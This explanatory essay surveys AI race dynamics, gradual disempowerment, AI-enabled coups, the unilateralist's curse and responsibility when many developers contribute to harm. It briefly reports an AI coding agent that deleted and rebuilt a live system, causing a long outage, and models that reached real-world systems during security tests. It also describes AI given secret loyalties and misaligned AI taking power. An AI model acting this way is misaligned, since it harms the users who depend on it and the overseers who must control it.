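Rendall and colleagues also warn of the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several actors can take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them decides for everybody. As an invented example, suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of holding back. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With twelve, it is about 7%. Having fewer developers improves the odds, but not enough unless they talk to one another and stop deciding independently.

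### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people routinely restrain valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. Grace wrote it to persuade the many people who feared AI but had long assumed that slowing it down was hopeless. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Without any explicit agreement, countries with quite different cultures have held back from cloning humans or editing their genes. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist there who had edited the genes of babies.

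Small obstacles can also hold up a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. If economic pressure were as strong as people tend to assume, someone would have acted sooner. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI habitually treat any pressure, however weak, as unlimited.

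Restraint does not always require a treaty. Grace observes that almost everyone avoids eating sand because eating it is in almost nobody's interest and people know this. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading good information might be enough to stop most of them.

These examples show that a technology can be valuable and still go unbuilt. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that cloned humans would not gain a quick advantage over its rivals. Grace also lists nuclear weapons among the restrained technologies. States have built far fewer than they could have, but they did build thousands.

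Grace therefore compares the incentives in three simple games. Two players each own ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. In a "suicide race", both players lose everything if either builds. In the intermediate game, building leads to destruction half the time and to an ordinary arms race otherwise. The table gives the average result for one player.

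| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players | −1 | −11 | −6 |

A player does better by building in the arms race and by not building in the suicide race, no matter what the other player does. If the chance of destruction is 50%, the best choice is to copy the other player.

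Under the same rules, a player's best choice depends on the probability of destruction, *p*. A player who builds alone gets 9 − 20*p* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is below 45%. A player whose rival is building gets −1 − 10*p* on average by joining in and −10 by abstaining, so joining is better if *p* is below 90%. When *p* is between 45% and 90%, each player therefore does best by copying the other.

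Grace stresses that the numbers are made up and that extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten units. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, so both players might well prefer that neither builds. But the upper limit stays at 90%, because in this game a rival who builds creates the same danger whether or not the other player builds too. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop could still have reason to keep building until the others stopped.

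In a more detailed model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and speed. In one version, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of the player's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. The player's best choice is still to spend everything on safety and let the rival win, because a rival's win with half the necessary safety is better than the player's own win with none. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace thinks the models probably aren't very good, but are better than the intuition that one must always race.

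### The race as a story

If each side does what it expects the other to do, believing that the other is racing can be enough to start a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early discussion of how talk of a race, as well as a real one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, went further in a 2025 paper, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, which says that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy of long-term economic development.

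According to a Transformer article that draws on its writer's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, China's main national plan for AI aims to spread AI through ordinary industries and does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build such a system would need. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

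There is also evidence that American companies use the story to get what they want. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on AI policy in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one example, in which OpenAI opposed rules on copyrighted training material by arguing that they would hurt America in the race. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill, though not necessarily because of the website.

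Politicians use the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes that the fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI, and cites a Senate hearing at which a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China. According to Lawfare, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A leader who believes this can approve a system while admitting that it is dangerous, and responsibility seems to pass to the rival who would otherwise have built it.

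Talk of an AI race may also create one. In July 2025 the US government published an AI plan that declared a race for global dominance in its opening line. At a conference in Shanghai that week, attended by a researcher from the think tank New America, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates critics' fear that American talk of a race weakens the people in China who might prevent one.

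The evidence that companies use the story of Chinese competition for their own ends is stronger than the evidence that the story causes the race. American developers would compete for customers, staff and investors even if nobody mentioned China. The story does have some basis, since the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence, and their models are close behind the American ones. Some people who tell the story sincerely believe it. But Anthropic has used it to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, while Sacks used it to argue for looser ones. People who accept the story can therefore still choose between very different policies, so it is a poor excuse for any particular one.

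Giving up the story would not end the race by itself either. A company that stopped talking about China would still face its American competitors, and a rival already racing would have to notice the change and trust it. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, an American decision to slow down would be far less futile than its opponents claim.

### Conflict, protest and changes of mind

In most accounts of a gradual loss of control, the public does surprisingly little. Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse, such as when economic trouble weakens the state and a weaker state lets the economy get worse. A realistic scenario would also include feedback that slows the process. For example, layoffs might lead to strikes, and strikes to laws that limit automation.

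Jedlička starts from how people interpret events. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Reactions to AI will likewise depend on what people believe about it. When a company lays off its staff, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the cause.

People who share a belief can organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI, protesters have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička expects opposition to AI to grow, partly because AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may organize better than earlier workers did. They could clash with a bloc of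 "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on the industry.

Countries would also respond differently to automation. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, so either might slow or redirect automation in ways the United States would not. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely, and expects countries to take different paths and sometimes reverse course.

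Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps well before anyone builds it. People could then prevent a predicted loss of human control, if enough of them believed the prediction and acted in time.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider checks from governments and the public but expect them to weaken once the economy and the state need people less. Jedlička is right that they say little about strikes, protest movements or political conflict. How effective these would be remains in dispute, and Jedlička offers historical parallels but no estimate.

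Some of the parallels are discouraging. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that today's protests are too small to stop AI, and that suppressing a revolt can leave a government more firmly in charge for decades.

To be effective, resistance would have to come early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting. A strike by screenwriters hurts a studio that cannot make films without them, but would do little harm if AI could write the scripts. Resistance would also have to happen in many places at once, since a company could move its work out of a country that banned it. Differences between countries make it less likely that all of them will refuse to hand over control, though also less likely that they will all hand it over in the same way.

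### Slack in the economy

Critch's stories also assume that companies automate as soon as it is profitable. One commenter who admired his 2021 essay doubted this. He argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against businesses that automate. For example, a bank that could not keep up with its automated clients might go on serving slower ones for years. He expected that more detailed stories could answer most of these doubts.

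A rough calculation shows how much the objection could matter. Suppose fully automated companies begin with 1% of a market, so the others sell 99 times as much. If the ratio of the automated companies' sales to the others' grows by 10% a year, the automated companies will have half the market after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 years. If it grows by 50% a year, they will need about 11 years.

Inefficiency of this kind would slow the shift but probably not stop it, because new companies could automate without waiting for old ones to change their minds. The objection defeats the claim that competition forces every firm to automate at once, but not the claim that most of the economy would eventually be automated. It matters mainly because a slower shift would give voters many chances to change course, since forty-eight years is twelve American presidential terms.

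Another commenter pointed out that the slow versions of the production web require people to spend a long time ignoring chances to shut it down. The commenter could think of no exact historical precedent for this much stupidity, although the response to Covid-19 and the years before the Second World War came fairly close. The fast versions require much less stupidity, because the danger arrives before people have many chances to respond.

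### Known makers with no one in charge

If one of the leading developers builds a system that destroys humanity, that system will have an identifiable creator. Many people help build these systems, but we can still name the manufacturer of an aircraft that thousands of people helped build.

Naming the leading companies helps less to identify a creator when the harm comes from what many other businesses do with those companies' models, as in the antibiotic shortage with fifty vendors. A complete list of contributors is useful to an investigator, but being on the same list does not mean that they worked together.

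The claim that nobody has the duty to prevent a catastrophe also still holds. The people on the list have the power to slow AI down, but few of them have been made responsible for doing so. Ferguson finds that neither the race between companies nor the race between superpowers is meaningfully regulated, so only money and physical limits hold them back. The US government has resisted states' attempts to regulate AI and has left the matter to Congress. The European Commission can restrict access to models, but only in its own market. Some companies paused parts of their work in 2026, but did so by choice.

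Knowing who could stop at least shows whom to ask. Grace notes that American officials who say they would slow down if it weren't for China imply that China could end the race. A Chinese proposal for both countries to slow down together would test whether the officials meant it.

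## The case that concentrated control is the greater danger

Several writers think a single owner of the most powerful AI systems would be more dangerous than many separate developers, because nobody outside would be strong enough to correct the owner's mistakes, or to resist if the owner decided to rule. Single ownership, by a government or a project run by several governments, is still an obvious remedy for having nobody in charge of AI as a whole. The owner would answer for everything the systems did, so it would be the identifiable creator of any catastrophe and would have a clear duty to prevent one.

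### Staff who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI does the work of soldiers, officials and technicians, a very small group could take power without their cooperation.

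Suppose a plot needs fifty officers, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If machines replace forty-five of them, the chance falls to about 23%. Real officers don't decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to keep secret.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could gain concentrated control. A head of government could openly demand AI systems that obey only one person. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after other people came to rely on it. Or a few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

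Intent alignment doesn't help here, because a system that reliably does what its principal wants will carry out a coup if the principal wants one. A developer could train its systems to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training could later remove the refusal. A comment under *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their systems to carry out the coup and could not easily use humans to keep those systems in check.

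One company among several could also attempt a coup, but its rivals and the government would have their own AI to detect and resist it. If a single owner controlled the AI, others would have nothing comparable. This is one reason Davidson, who considers gradual disempowerment much less likely, worries about extreme concentration of power.

### Defense without a center

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more hopeful argument for keeping power dispersed. In *d/acc* (2025), which develops an earlier essay, he proposes speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. The two aims support each other because small communities can look after themselves when defense is easy. If attack is easy instead, Buterin expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest.

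Buterin's main illustration is an imagined epidemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that receive an update for the new virus the day after scientists sequence it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if infected, and the outbreak dies out in two months. Without these defenses, it would have been five times worse than Covid-19. Nobody had to give an order, and the defenses would have worked even if the government had been foolish or corrupt.

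Central authorities can also create the danger themselves. Buterin points out that Covid-19 may have come from virus research funded by several governments (its origin is still disputed), and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. Buterin thinks armed forces, which take frightening risks and make mistakes, are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. A government that regulates AI will normally exempt its own military, and if it were also the sole owner of advanced AI, that exemption would cover all the systems that mattered.

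The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without expecting superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think such limits would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. The limits would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. Similarly, malicious programs called worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only those companies' researchers can study them closely enough to find their flaws.

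Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to take harm and keep functioning. They would put most defenses at the places an attacker has to reach. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, because the attacker's other steps happen elsewhere. An email filter, a browser warning or a trained employee can stop the theft no matter which model wrote the message. Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. Narayanan and Kapoor would also spread oversight among several regulators, ideally competing with one another, so that no single regulator's error leaves everyone unprotected.

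Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition and open models make society more resilient if AI remains an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They call this tension inescapable and recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now, while being ready to change course. Buterin similarly criticizes people who want to decentralize AI without strengthening defenses, because he thinks they have no good answer to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to machines.

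### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection to dispersed control is that having more developers creates more chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake, even if they all mean well.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) attributes the unilateralist's curse, which Rendall and colleagues see in AI development, to random errors of judgment. Even if every member of a group wants only the common good, some may overestimate the value of a harmful step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and the step is taken if even one of them acts.

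In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the step has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and with four people, the chance that someone takes it is about 50%.

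The model fits the release of open weights well, because one developer can release them and nobody can recall them. It may even understate the risk. The actors in the model have no private interest in acting, whereas a company may also profit from a release and fear that a rival will go first.

But the curse does not justify giving AI a single owner. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group can avoid it by letting its tallest member decide, because that removes the bias towards action. They reject this rule partly because it gives no protection if the tallest member has poor judgment, and a sole owner of AI would pose the same problem. Majority voting does better, since one person's wild estimate no longer decides the outcome. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers together.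 They kept to the pause until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

People who can't consult one another can still become more cautious. Someone about to act alone should treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, that person should go ahead when the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people can act, each should go ahead only when their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

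The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a step. A treaty that needs every signature can fail because one country misjudges it. Giving each developer or government a veto over safety measures would likewise bias the group against adopting them.

Critics reply that society owes a great deal to people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* says people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than failed ones. They also concede that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone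 benefited them. These arguments don't apply very well to a release that could kill everyone, because no number of earlier successes could make up for it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How much one mistake matters depends on the technology. Nick Bostrom considers the worst cases in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One of his examples is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The method would become widely known within a few years, and among billions of people, some would want to destroy a city. We have avoided this only because nuclear bombs happen to require materials that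 are very hard to make.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and the world can't reliably solve its most serious cooperation problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

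Bostrom's "Type-2b" vulnerability closely resembles uncoordinated development. In it, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. His example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. As in the production web, no participant needs to be malicious or powerful.

The two general remedies Bostrom considers are policing good enough to stop nearly any individual and global institutions strong enough to make states cooperate. In the most extreme version of this policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors all the time. Bostrom suggests this could soon be affordable, since it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

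Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though it is often read as a plea for such a system. He also concedes the main point against central control, that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, people might never get to try anything else.

Constant surveillance and agreement between states suit different dangers. Surveillance matters most when one person can do enormous harm quickly. Emissions build up slowly and in plain view, so governments could deal with even the severe version of global warming by punishing polluters afterwards, provided enough governments agreed to do it. A production web that grew over decades would probably also call for agreement between states rather than constant surveillance of everyone, since mines and factories are hard to hide.

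Buterin also accepts some central power for emergencies, but tries to design it so that no single party controls it. Under his proposal, industrial AI chips would run only if they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. All three would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the chips. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so a government could not shut down its rivals' machines and keep its own running. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In terms of the curse, giving each body a veto over continuing deliberately biases the group towards caution.

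### When others can contain a failure

If each developer has a 5% chance of making a ruinous release over some period, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one such release is about 23% with five developers and 92% with fifty. Fifty developers together would be as safe as one only if each reduced its own risk from 5% to about 0.1%.

The table also shows what happens if the developers share a flaw, or if the others can usually stop a bad release before it becomes ruinous.

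| Assumption | One developer | Five developers | Fifty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no containment | 5% | 23% | 92% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 5% | 14% | 73% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent errors, others contain 90% of bad releases | 5% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Independent errors, others contain 99% of bad releases | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

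Shared flaws reduce the chance that anything goes wrong, but they make a failure much worse. If all fifty developers build on the same faulty base model, there is a 5% chance that they all fail at once, leaving nobody to help. If just five developers each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about one in three million. Having many developers therefore protects people only if the developers differ in ways that matter, and thousands of products built from a handful of base models may be less varied than they look.

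Developers' errors do seem to be related, since four rival companies made much the same kind of mistake within a few months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

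A single developer has no rivals to contain its failures, so its risk stays at 5%. Five developers are safer than one if the others can contain at least 80% of bad releases, but fifty are safer only if they can contain about 98%. These figures leave out the risk of a coup, which would add to the single owner's risk. They also assume that a single owner would be as careful as each competitor, but an owner without competitors would have less reason to hurry and perhaps less reason to listen to critics.

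Which danger is greater therefore depends mostly on whether the rest of the world can contain one failure. Bostrom compares two hypothetical technologies. With the first, five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. With the second, the same group could spend a year making a germ that would kill billions once released anywhere, and civilization would probably end within a few years. The two technologies are equally easy to use and differ only in whether the damage stays in one place.

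If one of several comparable companies or countries tries to seize power, the others may be able to stop it, but they can't stop the only owner of advanced AI, and the result could be as permanent as extinction.

### Cyberattacks in late 2026

Computer security offers some evidence, because attackers and defenders both now use AI and many of the models are open. In late September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Martin reported that, by then, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

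By November 24, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined automated hacking tools, originally built for people to test their own defenses, with cheap, capable open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks disabled services and others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

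Once capable models were cheap and public, no developer could take them away from the attackers, and the attacks multiplied within a few months. This supports the worry about many independent actors. However, closing the open models would not have been enough, because the attackers were also using closed ones through resellers.

The same report supports the case for resilience. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and the tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do before. The agency's view is that established security practices are not obsolete, but that AI has left less margin for error for organizations that neglect the basics. AI was also helping to repair software. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet,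 had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

But some of the attacks succeeded, probably because the victims had neglected basic precautions, and a fix protects only the organizations that install it. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and face real danger. They add that governments have done little to protect them, because resilience requires many agencies to act together, while a restriction on AI companies may need only one order. So although defenses could spread as fast as attacks, in practice they have spread more slowly.

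These attacks are also weak evidence about whether the world could contain an engineered germ, or an AI system that copied itself faster than people could remove it. People can restore a computer from a backup, and a break-in at one company usually leaves most others working.

Slow defenders also have less time to respond. On December 1 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, one with no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organizations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours. A large bank might be able to do this, but most schools probably couldn't.

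## Whether responsibility disappears when many people act

Philosophers and courts have long dealt with harms that many people caused together, and they seldom conclude that no one was responsible. Critch and Russell's phrase "diffusion of responsibility" suggests instead that responsibility shrinks as more people contribute to a harm, until nobody has enough to matter. If that were true, nobody would be to blame for a catastrophe that resulted from many companies' work and, more seriously, nobody would have had a duty to prevent it.

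### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of deciding who is morally responsible for the results of a modern government's decisions when many officials contribute to them in many ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organization. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each official helped to cause the result and did so voluntarily, which takes longer when there are many contributors but involves the same questions.

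Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s to six patients, some of whom died. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, finds the same barriers in systems that learn from data. Only the first depends on how many people are involved. The other three are customs of the software industry that would protect even a company that made the whole product by itself.

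*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish between causing a harm, having the job of preventing it, being legally liable for it and being morally responsible for it. In the antibiotic shortage, the wholesaler that posted the mistaken notice was a cause, but it might not deserve much blame for an honest typing error. Blame and liability concern what has already happened. For an existential risk, the duty of prevention matters far more, since there may be nobody left afterwards to assign blame or liability.

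### Machines that their makers cannot predict

A single maker might also escape responsibility if nobody could have predicted what its machine would do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they have enough control over it. Normally the manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. This doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting and the company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. A machine that learns by trial and error will also make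 mistakes even if its makers built it well.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. This concession applies to many cases, because a company that can't predict a particular error may still know that errors will happen and can limit the damage any one of them can do. The vendor of the ordering agent could have set a spending limit without knowing anything about antibiotics. The argument for a responsibility gap is most convincing when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

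Recent disputes have mostly been about which of several candidates should answer for a machine's actions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a cloud service but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called it "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have stepped in fast enough, and that Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule to agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and awarded C$812 to a customer who had relied on the chatbot's advice. Medsker and Virmani point out that this case was unusually easy because it had one victim, one company and a clear cause.

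### Three companies and one disaster

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each release a software component that is harmless by itself. Any two of the components together are enough to cause a catastrophe. All three release their components, and the catastrophe follows.

Under the usual "but for" test of causation, a person caused a harm only if it would not have happened without their act. Suppose developers A, B and C each release a component, and any two of the components are enough to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe would still have happened if any one developer had held back, so under the test none of them caused it, even though nobody else contributed.

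In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses a simpler case, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. Given the other shot, neither made the victim worse off. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither person acted wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

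Parfit then had to say who belongs to the responsible group. If the two shooters and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with it. Parfit's rule is that the responsible group is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This picks out the two shooters. It doesn't give a single answer for the three companies, because any two of them could have prevented the catastrophe by both holding back. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue that needs four people to stand on a platform and gets five, and he said that the rule needed an addition. A natural addition is to count everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups, which includes all three companies and still excludes Astaire.

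Parfit's principle also counts joining in a harm as wrong only if people know the facts and believe that enough others will join in too. It doesn't cover A if A had no idea what B and C were building. Developers who don't coordinate may often lack this knowledge, as they did when Group A's system came across Group B's algorithm.

Four years later, in an unfinished draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to sets of acts. He now thought it was enough to ask what each person should do, given what they have reason to believe. Company A doesn't know for certain what the others will do, so it has to consider three possibilities.

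| How many of the other two release | If A releases | If A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| One | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Both | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Holding back never makes the catastrophe more likely and might prevent it. If A thinks that each of the others has an independent 90% chance of releasing, the chance of catastrophe is 81% if A holds back and 99% if A releases. If A puts each chance at 99%, releasing still adds about two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths with eight billion lives at stake. Parfit argued in 1984 that such chances count, since no nuclear engineer should ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

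"Somebody else will do it anyway" is therefore a poor excuse unless the speaker is virtually certain of it. But Parfit's later view does excuse a company that is certain. If both of the others were sure to release, and A would lose something by holding back, its sacrifice would be pointless. Developers who say that a dangerous system is coming anyway, and that they will at least build it more carefully, are making this kind of argument. They also profit from building it, which is a reason to doubt that they are as certain as they say.

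Some harms have no threshold and just build up, like the "AI pollution" that worries Critch and Krueger. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, yet the victims suffer as much as if each had their own torturer. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as if they had tortured a single victim on their own. By the same reasoning, a company can do serious wrong by knowingly weakening people's control over the economy, even if its contribution is too small to measure.

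### Causes, alternatives and voids

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees also find all three companies responsible, but through different reasoning. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold a person responsible for an outcome on three conditions. The person must be capable of acting deliberately and telling right from wrong, their conduct must have helped to cause the outcome, and they must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

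For the second condition, they use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. The components from A and B were enough together, and B's alone was not, so A's release is a cause. The same reasoning applies to B and C. Each company could also have withheld its component, which then could not have contributed.

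The word "reasonable" allows some excuses. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that they could have stopped only by seriously risking someone's life. In the production web, companies that keep their human managers go out of business, so a director might say that refusing to automate was never a reasonable option. This excuse is weak for a large company that can see where the process is heading, because bankruptcy is much less bad than helping to cause an extinction. It is better for a clerk or a small supplier, who would lose their livelihood by refusing and change almost nothing.

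It is also hard to fault people for conduct that is normally harmless. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) discusses herders who ruin a shared pasture by grazing their cattle, which nobody would normally think wrong. A company that automates its accounts department early in the production web is in much the same position.

Their later paper describes "responsibility voids", or outcomes for which no individual is responsible. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each had a one-half chance of missing the other wherever they went, so neither could have done better. Two AI companies would be in the same situation if each had to choose one of two safety protocols, the combination was dangerous, and they couldn't communicate. Real companies usually can communicate, and are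 then responsible if they don't.

A more serious void occurs if everyone involved justifiably but falsely believes that their own conduct can't contribute to the harm. Braham and van Hees once argued that such voids are too peculiar to worry about in committees, but admit the argument is not very convincing elsewhere. If Group B tested its algorithm with care, and neither group had any reason to expect the two systems to meet, nobody might be responsible for the resulting MPAI. This is the best philosophical case for the claim in the category's name, but it weakens over time, because each published warning about dangerous combinations makes it harder for a developer to justify not having thought of them.

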